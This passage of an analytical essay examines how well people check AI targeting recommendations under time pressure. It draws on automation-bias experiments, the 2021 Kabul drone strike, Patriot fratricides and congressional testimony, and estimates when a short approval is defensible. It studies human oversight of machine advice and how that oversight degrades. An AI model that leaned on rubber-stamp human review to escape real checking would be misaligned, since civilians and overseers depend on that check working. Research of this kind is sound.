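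Commanders can get their forces to take more care to spare civilians by asking for it. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which analyses thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, reports that when commanders in Afghanistan emphasised sparing civilians as well as being effective, their forces looked for safer ways to carry out their missions. It also finds that some civilians died because nobody had noticed they were in the area of fire. Software that searches drone video for vehicles could also search for people near the target, and a headquarters could report how often this led someone to call off a strike.

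## What do experiments show about people checking machine advice under time pressure?

The calculation of wrong approvals used invented catch rates of a half and a fifth. Experiments can measure these rates, because the experimenter decides which advice is wrong and can count how often people accept it. The participants are mostly students, members of the public or doctors, and they look at aircraft, luggage or tissue samples rather than target folders.

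### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues published the experiment that most closely resembles targeting. A year earlier, they had invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take an online survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed it. They compared these cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

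Each participant saw pictures of aircraft and had to identify each one as friend or enemy. A guide showed three features to look for: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. In five practice rounds there was no time limit, and participants learned immediately whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In the first five, enough of the aircraft was visible to check the answer against the guide. The last five were harder, and one of the three features could be completely hidden.

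After the participant answered, a "team member" usually sent advice. The survey described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often people in the five easier rounds gave up a correct answer because an AI adviser contradicted it. Cadets did this in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). They treated not following correct advice as algorithm aversion, and its rate was 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less averse to algorithms.

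### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues also give adjusted rates of automation bias, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These are about twice the unadjusted rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent because they cover only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The unadjusted rates seem to include trials in which the AI was right and so couldn't have misled anyone. The adjusted rates also allow for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, which made little difference. They are the better measure of how often a person follows a machine when it is wrong.

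The 45 percent is harder to interpret. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, or about 258, the 229 trials counted as rejections would be almost nine in ten of those. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, right advice contradicted them only about 60 times, and in the other 200 or so trials they already agreed with it. The 45 percent therefore probably includes many trials in which cadets kept a right answer, and it doesn't show that they reject good advice eleven times as often as they follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that people may keep their answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

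Wrong advice gets through when a reviewer gives up a right answer, but also when she has already made the same mistake herself, so subtracting 8.3 from 100 does not give the catch rate. Suppose again that cadets got 77 percent of the easier aircraft right at first. When the AI was wrong, about 8 percent of all answers changed from right to wrong, leaving a catch rate of roughly 69 percent. The civilians scored only 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance, and the same calculation gives them a catch rate of about a third. Both rates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

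On this estimate, when cadets failed to catch wrong advice, it was mostly because they misread the aircraft themselves and less often because they deferred to the machine. A force that wants to catch more wrong advice may therefore gain more from reviewers who can judge the evidence well than from warnings about trusting computers. The estimate also makes the civilians' behaviour look less foolish, because someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by following advice that may be better than a guess.

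### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped, though they say they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets something about AI, and the cadets scored about twice as high as the civilians on a short test of AI knowledge. The cadets were also more sceptical, with more of them disagreeing than agreeing that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the civilians, more agreed than disagreed.

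The cadets changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when told it was still in training (4.6 percent). The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference in either group.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' greater trust in the tested adviser as well judged, and outside the laboratory a tested system normally deserves more trust. In the experiment, however, the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, so the cadets gave weight to a label that did not reflect any difference in accuracy. Relying on such a label is only as safe as the tests behind it are sound. Lavender's users also had one, a 90 percent accuracy rate based on one sample at one setting.

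Other differences between the groups could also explain the gap. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people became familiar with AI in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. The cadets were also far better at recognising aircraft in the practice rounds. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

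The civilians came from a larger study with the same design. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to judge it best. The results roughly fit that pattern. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most.

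If that pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make reviewers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. But the evidence for it is weak. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes that followed good advice, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. Their study also included very few experts, with only 25 of 9,016 respondents answering both questions on AI knowledge correctly.

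### Does less time mean more trust in the machine?

The aircraft experiments can't answer this question, although all the participants had a time limit. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds when the adviser was an AI. But those rounds combined a tighter limit with a worse view of the aircraft, and they always came last. The increase was slightly larger, 4.1 points, when the adviser was human, which suggests that people who find a task hard rely on whatever help they have. The time limit also applied to the first identification, before any advice arrived, so the experiments don't isolate how time pressure affects people's checking of a machine's advice.

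In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied time pressure separately from other factors. They recruited 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each session, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI program, which was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

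A genetic test needs enough tumour cells in a sample to work, so Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25 percent. They counted a case of automation bias when an expert working alone had correctly judged whether a sample met the threshold, but switched to the program's wrong answer in the second session. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. In 29 others, the program's advice led an expert to correct a wrong answer.

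Experts made the mistake equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. But the mistakes were larger under the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues infer that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That may be true, but the errors varied so widely that chance could easily produce such a gap between two groups of 19.

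They have better evidence that the experts gave the program more weight when they had less time. They measured this as

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|),

where I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final one. An expert who first estimated 20 percent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. Someone who ignored the AI would score 0, and someone who adopted its figure would score 1. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. It is a small difference, though. With estimates of 20 and 40, it moves the final answer from 29.6 to 30.8.

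The experts never repeated the task without the program, so some of the changes over two weeks may be ordinary inconsistency. This weakness affects all these figures. Pathologists are known to disagree a good deal about tumour percentages, and the same person may not give the same estimate twice.

The program also made the experts' estimates more accurate overall. Without a countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they had the program, and with a countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. A hospital that removed the program to prevent the 38 bad changes would probably get worse estimates. More experienced participants relied on the program less, which protected them from its errors but may also have made them miss some of its good advice.

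### Experiments on both sides

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found a stronger effect in a task closer to targeting. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid, and those with less time depended on the aid more. This improved the overall result when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. Rice and colleagues suggest time pressure as a possible way to get people to use good automation they would otherwise ignore.

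In another experiment, participants acted as planners matching missiles to missions. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning* reports that they used the automation significantly more often as time ran short, but with no significant change in how they solved the problem. Greater use of a tool therefore doesn't by itself show that people have stopped thinking. These participants chose when to ask for help, whereas a reviewer in a targeting cell receives nominations whether or not she asks for them.

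One explanation for greater reliance is that weighing a recommendation takes mental effort, and people in a hurry can spare less. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) describes people shifting from deliberate to intuitive decisions under stress. Someone who would normally ask why a program had marked a warehouse as a target might instead go by her general feeling about the program.

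Rosbach and colleagues, however, cite work by the psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) describes a visual-search experiment in which people searched less thoroughly under time pressure and also when they had an automated aid. The person and the aid together did worse than the aid would have done alone.

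When people see the advice also seems to matter. In two luggage-screening experiments, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, with or without advice from software. In the first, the advice appeared before they looked at the bag, and having less time made them perform worse with or without the software. In the second, the advice appeared after they had inspected the bag, and having less time hurt only the people without the software. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, which is evidence against treating it as a cure.

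When a person and a program together do worse than the program alone, the person seems to be adding errors. That is a fair reason to remove the person from a task in which both answer the same question, such as whether a bag contains a weapon. In targeting, they should be answering different questions, since recognising a truck doesn't settle what it carries. A reviewer who spends her few seconds repeating the program's work may well make the result worse, but the scores in these experiments don't measure what she adds by checking what the program can't see.

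### When is there enough time to check?

The results are easier to reconcile if we consider how long a useful check takes. Suppose that comparing an aircraft with the guide takes 5 seconds. An attentive reviewer whose limit is cut from 10 seconds to 7 still has enough time, so she should do about as well as before. If the limit falls to 3 seconds, she can't finish the comparison and must either follow the advice or guess. Following the advice is then the sensible choice if the machine is right more often than her guesses.

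This would explain why Rice and colleagues found that depending on an aid helped when the aid was reliable and did harm when it was unreliable. It also fits a suggestion, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, that automation bias may depend partly on how complicated the machine's output is to verify. And it would explain why the countdown had so little effect on the pathologists. They are used to estimating tumour percentages at a glance, because counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so 10 seconds may have been nearly enough.

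Some people rely less on a machine when they hurry. A likely reason is that they can save time either by accepting the advice unchecked or by ignoring it and glancing at the evidence themselves, and they tend to choose whichever is quicker. A luggage screener may be able to glance at a bag faster than she can read an alert. An officer with a list of recommended targets can usually accept one faster than he can reject it, since rejecting it means opening the folder and finding a reason. If so, time pressure should increase reliance more in targeting than in luggage screening, but these experiments didn't test this.

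If a check requires a minimum time, it is hard to set a rule for review times, because the catch rate may barely change between 10 seconds and 7, or between 30 minutes and 25, but could collapse below that minimum. The average review times in the table of nominations therefore can't be converted into catch rates without knowing what the reviewers had to look up. In some cases extra time achieves nothing, as with the voice check that B. described in Gaza.

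### Reliable aids and rare faults

A large number of targets can weaken checking even when nobody is in a hurry, because reviewers get used to the machine being right. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the research on automation bias and concluded, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Looking closely at the next recommendation seems more worthwhile to a reviewer who has just seen the program fail than to one who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row.

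This fits the accounts of B. and the American artillery targeter, who both checked less as they came to trust their software. Neither had a reliable way to learn how often the software was wrong. Reviewers in that position can mistakenly assume that the software is accurate because nobody has complained.

People also miss more faults when faults are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Newly trained airport screeners showed the same effect in later experiments. Other researchers objected that many of the misses were hasty keypresses, because volunteers who could correct their last answer missed far fewer tools. That objection matters for targeting because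 an officer can sometimes withdraw an approval, but only before the aircraft arrives.

Part of the reason is the way people search. Someone who checks items one at a time can stop as soon as she finds a fault, but she has to check every item to conclude that there isn't one. Reviewers who rarely find faults learn to give up earlier, and reviewers who are short of time have to. Both cut short the searches that haven't turned up anything yet, which are the ones most likely to contain a well-hidden fault.

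The software can also direct attention to the wrong place. In another experiment, airport screeners used a program that detects explosives. When it raised an alarm about one part of a bag, they missed more knives elsewhere in the bag. A targeting program that highlights a suspected launcher could distract an analyst from the house beside it in the same way.

More accurate software can reduce wrong approvals even if it makes reviewers less likely to catch errors. In the earlier example of 5,000 nominations, raising the share that are right from 90 to 98 percent cuts wrong approvals from 250 to 50 if reviewers still catch half of the errors. If trust in the better program and the rarity of its mistakes lower the catch rate to a fifth, reviewers approve 80 of the 100 wrong nominations, still far fewer than 250.

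In this example, the reviewers stop 250 wrong attacks with the old program but only 20 with the new one. An armed force could then truthfully report that its system makes fewer mistakes than before, even though the human approval it presents as the safeguard prevents far fewer wrong attacks.

The aircraft experiment was a poor test of either effect. Its AI adviser was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would accept, and each participant saw only ten aircraft. Participants had no time to become complacent, and mistakes were too common to be surprising. The cadets' 8.3 percent could therefore understate how often the same people would follow wrong advice late in a long shift with a program that is nearly always right.

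### What the participants didn't have to face

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the whole survey, while B. spoke of checking dozens of targets every day in a war that went on for months. None of the experiments described here followed reviewers through weeks of approvals, so they can't show how quickly checking deteriorates or whether it recovers after a serious mistake.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel time pressure because many specimens are waiting, not because a clock is counting down. A participant working against a countdown gains nothing by finishing early, whereas a reviewer with a queue can use each minute saved on the next case. Reviewers could benefit from this by spending longer on doubtful cases, but it could also lead them to hurry through every case, including those for which they had enough time.

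In the aircraft experiment, participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice. A targeting officer usually sees the recommendation first, which makes an independent opinion harder to form. Participants also had a picture and a guide that, in the easier rounds, were enough to prove the adviser wrong, while an officer may have only a folder whose pages all repeat the same old entry. The survey accepted only two answers, friendly or enemy. The most useful response to a doubtful nomination is to hold it and ask for a recent photograph, and participants had no similar option.

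The design could detect errors of commission but not errors of omission. Officials described errors of omission among Central Command staff who relied on Maven to flag old intelligence.

The participants also had no superior who wanted more approvals. They lost nothing by disagreeing with the adviser, and nobody compared their output with a colleague's. Kahn and colleagues suggest using teams in a laboratory to study what happens when an organisation orders its staff to trust an algorithm too much.

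Not all of these differences make the experimental rates too low. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. An officer approving an air strike who knows a family may die could look harder than a student identifying aircraft for course credit. She may also reject good advice more often, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did under extreme stress.

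Experience could also help or hurt. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the program, which suggests that experienced targeting officers might do better than cadets. But a pathologist with 15 years' experience has probably learned from later results how often her estimates were right, while a targeting officer may never get that feedback. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and mid- and late-career officers. Some of these people may already approve targets as part of their job.

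## How long does a real check take, and when can it be short?

The American targeting manual sets no minimum time for checking a target, and no other public source gives a reliable one. A check has to last long enough for the reviewer to find out what she needs to know, and the best way to estimate how long that takes is to go through the questions she has to answer about a particular target.

### A launcher in a field and a house in a town

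Suppose software nominates two targets. One is a rocket launcher in open ground, which an officer is already watching through a drone's camera. The other is a house in a town, where a man lives whom a program has given a high score for belonging to an armed group. The times below are illustrative guesses at how long each question takes to answer if nothing goes wrong.

| Question | Launcher | House |
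|---|---|---|
| Is it what the nomination claims? | 20 seconds to recognise the raised rockets | 2 hours to read the evidence behind the score and compare it with a second source |
| Is the information current? | No extra time, because the picture is live | 15 minutes to get a new image and read it |
| Is it a lawful target? | 5 seconds, under orders that already cover launchers | 30 minutes for a lawyer to consider the man's role |
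| Who else is there? | 60 seconds to search the ground around it | 24 hours to watch who comes and goes |
| Is the expected harm excessive? | 10 seconds if the field is empty | 45 minutes to estimate the harm and weigh it |
| Is there a better way or time? | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Has anything changed since? | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Total | 2 minutes | 28 hours |

The gap would still be huge if any of these guesses were halved or doubled. Most of the gap comes from the time spent watching the house. A shorter watch could miss part of the household, because the children may be at school at noon and nobody may go in or out at night. The two-minute check of the launcher depends on the field being empty. If the launcher were parked beside a farmhouse, the officer would have to find out who lives there, and her check would start to resemble the one for the house.

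The closest thing to a practitioner's figure comes from General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command in 2021. In a briefing after a mistaken drone strike in Kabul, he said his forces hadn't had time to develop a "pattern of life", meaning the routine of the people at a place (U.S. Central Command, 2021). They had watched their target for about eight hours. McKenzie was explaining a failure, so he had reason to stress the shortage of time. But if eight hours is too little to learn someone's routine, a full day to check a house is not excessive.

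A cell of 20 people working 12 hours a day could check 7,200 such launchers, but only eight houses. If software counted the people entering and leaving, and analysts needed almost no time to confirm the count, only the four hours of other work per house would remain, and the cell could check 60 houses a day. Each house would still have to wait a day, because dividing the work among analysts doesn't shorten the time the house must be watched.

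A commander who can't wait has one safe shortcut, which is to assume that everyone who might live in the house is at home and strike only if the attack would be acceptable even then. If the assumption is wrong, fewer people die than he expected. The officers who described Israel's estimates of civilian harm in Gaza said their program instead lowered its count of residents because some of the neighbourhood had left.

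### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an Islamic State attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. McKenzie said that in the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. The intelligence repeatedly indicated that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

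At 8:52 that morning a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the Americans linked to Islamic State. As many as six drones were watching the compound, and the team followed the car for the rest of the day. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. McKenzie insisted that "this was not a rushed strike".

Investigators interviewed 29 people for a separate review led by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), he described the bias as interpreting a series of reports as support for one assumption without considering other theories. He pointed out that the same intelligence could also have been read as harmless.

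Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, by a former US official, gives examples from the strike. The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. The team saw Ahmadi receive a laptop bag from his boss, which matched intelligence about the airport attack. He filled large containers with water because the supply at his home was unreliable, and the team mistook them for explosives.

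Each new observation should change the odds that the driver is a militant by the ratio

P(observation if he is a militant) / P(observation if he is a civilian).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance a driver is a bomber. He then loads containers into his car, which a bomber would do on nine days in ten and an aid worker with a poor water supply would do on six days in ten. The ratio of those two rates is 1.5, so the chance rises only to 27 percent. A team that doesn't consider the water supply might assume that a civilian would do this on one day in ten, which makes the ratio 9 and raises its estimate to 69 percent. After a second, separate observation of the same kind, the chance should be 36 percent, but the team would put it at 95 percent. A team that misjudges what innocent people do can therefore become more certain the longer it watches.

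The team spent almost all of the eight hours following the car and had only about two minutes to find out who else was in the courtyard where it stopped. By McKenzie's timeline, the car reached the last compound at 4:51 p.m. and the missile struck at 4:53. McKenzie said the team fired then because the car had stopped, which was supposed to reduce the risk to civilians. He also feared that the car could reach the airport, three kilometres away, in moments.

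Said found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. He told reporters that this was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer had to be looking for it. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that nobody saw the child at the time. With nine seconds left before the launch, the video showed two children and four adults, Said told the New York Times. Just Security cites reports that CIA analysts had signs that children were there, but the analysts were in a different place from the strike team and the warning didn't arrive in time.

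The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes one witness who heard of possible deaths about 20 minutes after the strike, and another who was told after about 25 minutes that civilians had been hidden from view in the courtyard. An explosion brings people into the open, so this doesn't prove that 25 more minutes beforehand would have saved them. But analysts had also switched from looking for a bomb to looking for civilians.

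Said found no violation of the law of war and thought the team's conclusion was not unreasonable given the information they had. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he calls the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that he also stressed he'd had weeks to study data that the team had to interpret in hours. The full report is classified, so outsiders can't judge the intelligence that he says supported the team's suspicion.

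Some of the missing checks were short, although more time would probably have helped too. The car stopped at the aid organisation's office at 9:35 a.m., and the team apparently didn't know whose office it was. There were more than seven hours to find out. The answer would have suggested an ordinary reason for the bags and the passengers, even though it wouldn't have proved that Ahmadi was innocent. Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information and a review of how strike teams look for civilians. One procedure against confirmation bias is red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue for the other explanation. An hour of red-teaming could have helped more than another eight hours of watching.

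### The case for speed

Waiting can also kill people. A missile on its way to a barracks leaves the defenders a few minutes at most. A platoon under fire may lose soldiers while headquarters looks for a second source. A launcher that drives off can fire at another town.

Commanders describe combat as a race through US Air Force colonel John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) explains that the side that finishes first has the advantage. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI is greatly increasing the speed at which commanders will have to complete the loop. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the choice of speed to deciding how fast to run with scissors, and said the present approach was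 to sprint.

Whether to wait depends on what each choice is likely to cost. Further checking saves more lives than it costs if

q × g × C > h,

where q is the chance that the nomination is wrong, g is how much the extra time raises the catch rate, C is the number of people a wrong strike would kill, and h is the number of deaths to expect from the delay.

Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong, and more time would catch half of those errors. For a house with six people in it, waiting saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.3 lives on average. If the target is a junior militant who will sleep there again tomorrow, a day's delay probably does much less harm than that, so the commander should wait. Now suppose defenders detect what looks like a missile that would kill 20 soldiers, but it could be an aircraft with a crew of two. At the same error rates, waiting to make sure saves 0.1 lives on average and loses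 18, because the missile is real nine times in ten. The defenders should fire, even though their information is no better than the commander's.

The calculation leaves out bystanders who die when the nomination is right, so it understates the value of looking longer at a home. It also ignores that a force can often protect itself while it waits. In Kabul, McKenzie said, the Americans closed the airport's gates during this period. That made it harder for a car bomb to reach them, so it was less dangerous to keep watching the Corolla. It didn't remove the threat, since rockets hit the airfield the next day.

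Even when there is no urgency, a quick check may be defensible because a machine may do better than exhausted or frightened people. The USS Vincennes in 1988 is an example, if Kahn and colleagues are right that the crew overrode a correct identification of the airliner. In that case, accepting the output at a glance would have been both faster and better. Kahn and colleagues describe the incident in one sentence, drawn from an earlier paper by Kahn, with little detail about what the crew saw on their screens. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that human judgment always improves safety.

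### What the Patriot crews trusted

Fifteen years later, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reports that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

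There were good reasons to make Patriot fast. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, thinks that stopping a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a human to control each step. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he also reports that the Army's early guidance was to avoid the automatic mode because its rules were too "brittle" for unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army came to trust the mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

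However, those nine missiles came amid some 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, but the relevant figure for a crew about to fire is the error rate per engagement. Patriot made only 11 engagements, and two of them were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives this rate as 18 percent and calls it unacceptable.

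The Defense Science Board found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq held few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries often had little contact with other units that might have known what was flying. An operator who doubted the screen would therefore have had few ways to check it.

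After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a check by having the batteries keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's defence ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

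The new step gave the officer a chance to look again, but he either didn't know or forgot that completing it meant approving an attack. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so the shootdowns supported his earlier argument, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the training.

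A general later asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More time to decide in that last minute would have helped them little. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes the main human failing as a loss of "effective control". Having effective control means that operators rather than the automated system make the final decision to shoot. The Defense Science Board recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

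A rule to follow either the machine or the crew's instincts is not safe unless someone has measured how often each is wrong in the conditions where they'll be working. Following the machine would have saved the airliner in 1988 but not the Tornado, and following the crew's instincts would not have saved the airliner.

### When a short approval is defensible

A reviewer can approve a target quickly and responsibly if she can see the answers to her questions at a glance, or if someone reliable has already answered them.

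- The class of target is narrow and recognisable. A rocket launcher looks like a rocket launcher, while membership of an armed group isn't visible at all.
- The force has settled the criteria in advance, when it had time to argue about them, and the reviewer knows which facts would make her refuse.
- The force has measured how often the system is wrong among the targets it proposes, in similar conditions and at the same settings.
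- Few civilians are likely to be nearby, so a mistake about the surroundings costs little.
- The urgency is real: waiting would let people die or let an important target escape, and the force has no safer way to protect itself.

The last condition, urgency, differs from the others because it gives the reviewer no information about the target. It can only excuse her for leaving some of the work undone. If the work is complete and recent, she can approve the target in ten seconds even when there is no urgency.

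| Condition | Incoming missile | Launcher in a field | Military airfield | Family home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow class | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criteria settled beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the visible facts |
| Known error rate | If tested in similar skies | If tested in similar terrain | Often unnecessary, since a runway is easy to confirm | Rarely |
| Few civilians | Usually, unless aircraft are near | Yes | Usually | No |
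| Real urgency | Yes | Often | Rarely | Rarely |

A hurried check is hardest to justify for fixed sites because they can't move. The final approval can still be short if the force has rechecked the sites beforehand, which didn't happen at Minab. The urgency there came largely from the planners' own timetable. Surprise can be a good military reason for striking many sites at once, but it doesn't require checking them all at once.

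Homes fail most of the conditions for a short check. The best argument for striking one quickly is that a senior commander has surfaced there for an hour after months in hiding. The urgency is real, and killing him might save many lives. But his enemies have known for months that he matters, so their analysts could have confirmed his identity and studied the houses he uses before he appeared. In the final hour, they would only need to establish that he is there and who is with him. If they can't find that out in time, the commander approving the strike must assume that the family is at home.

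This argument doesn't extend to the junior militants Lavender marked, because there were too many of them for the army to prepare a file on each. An alert that a man has just come home feels urgent to the person who receives it, but he'll probably come home again tomorrow.

### What witnesses told Congress

Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports testimony from a 16 September 2026 hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could notice a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty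 International USA warned that at such speeds it is hard to establish afterwards whether a human exercised any real judgment.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that small changes in a statistical system's input can greatly change its output, so a measured error rate may not hold in new conditions. A program that recognises launchers reliably in summer could do badly in snow, and a reviewer who approves its nominations in two minutes would be relying on a test that no longer applies. Mysyshyn wanted forces to test systems under realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt them.

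Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without knowing how accurate its strikes are, a force can't tell whether it meets the condition about error rates. Feldstein also cautioned against blaming AI for everything, since it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in satellite images. Those uses would shorten the check on a house without weakening it.

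The hearing testimony that Military Times reports includes no minimum review time and no measurement of how long American reviewers take. The hearing's clearest example of a good fast decision came from a soldier who had no targeting software. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot the men, who turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

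Ellison's check was brief, but he was looking at the man and could stop his squad from shooting. A program watching from above might have correctly reported two men with a machine gun, and an officer could have thought about that report for an hour without learning that one of them looked frightened. The story is also a single case that ended well. Another squad leader might have hesitated in front of real attackers and lost his men.

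### Saving judgment for the hard cases

Wood and Rebera (2026) focus mainly on people like Ellison in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that experienced soldiers notice things that matter in a situation, even things nobody could have written a rule for in advance. An opaque system, one whose users can't see how it gets from inputs to results, may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to attack him.

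Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited resource. Fatigue, stress and too many decisions use it up, and rest restores it ("a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision"). From this they conclude that, by default, a commander should not use an opaque system. She should consider using one only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the decisions that need it, and if simpler software or other people can't take over enough of the work.

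Their example is a commander who can handle the threats in front of her but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She might let a system launch interceptors by itself, or give it the whole targeting process for a limited set of targets such as incoming missiles and drones. These targets fit the conditions for a short approval well because they are a fairly narrow class and there is no time to deliberate about each one. She can then give more attention to decisions about striking houses.

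The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether commanders can tell how much judgment they have left. A tired commander has to assess this with the same judgment that is failing. Wood and Rebera respond that superiors should know their subordinates and take decisions away from those who aren't fit to make them. This works only if the superiors are less tired or less hurried than their subordinates.

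They also say that someone who has delegated tasks should finish the day with almost no judgment left, because having more left means she delegated too early. This part of the rule seems wrong for targeting. A commander who follows it has nothing in reserve for a surprise, and she approves the last targets of the day when she is least able to notice a fault in them. It would be safer to hand over missile defence early, if tests support it, and to stop approving strikes on homes well before she is exhausted.

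## Does a hurried approval satisfy the laws of war?

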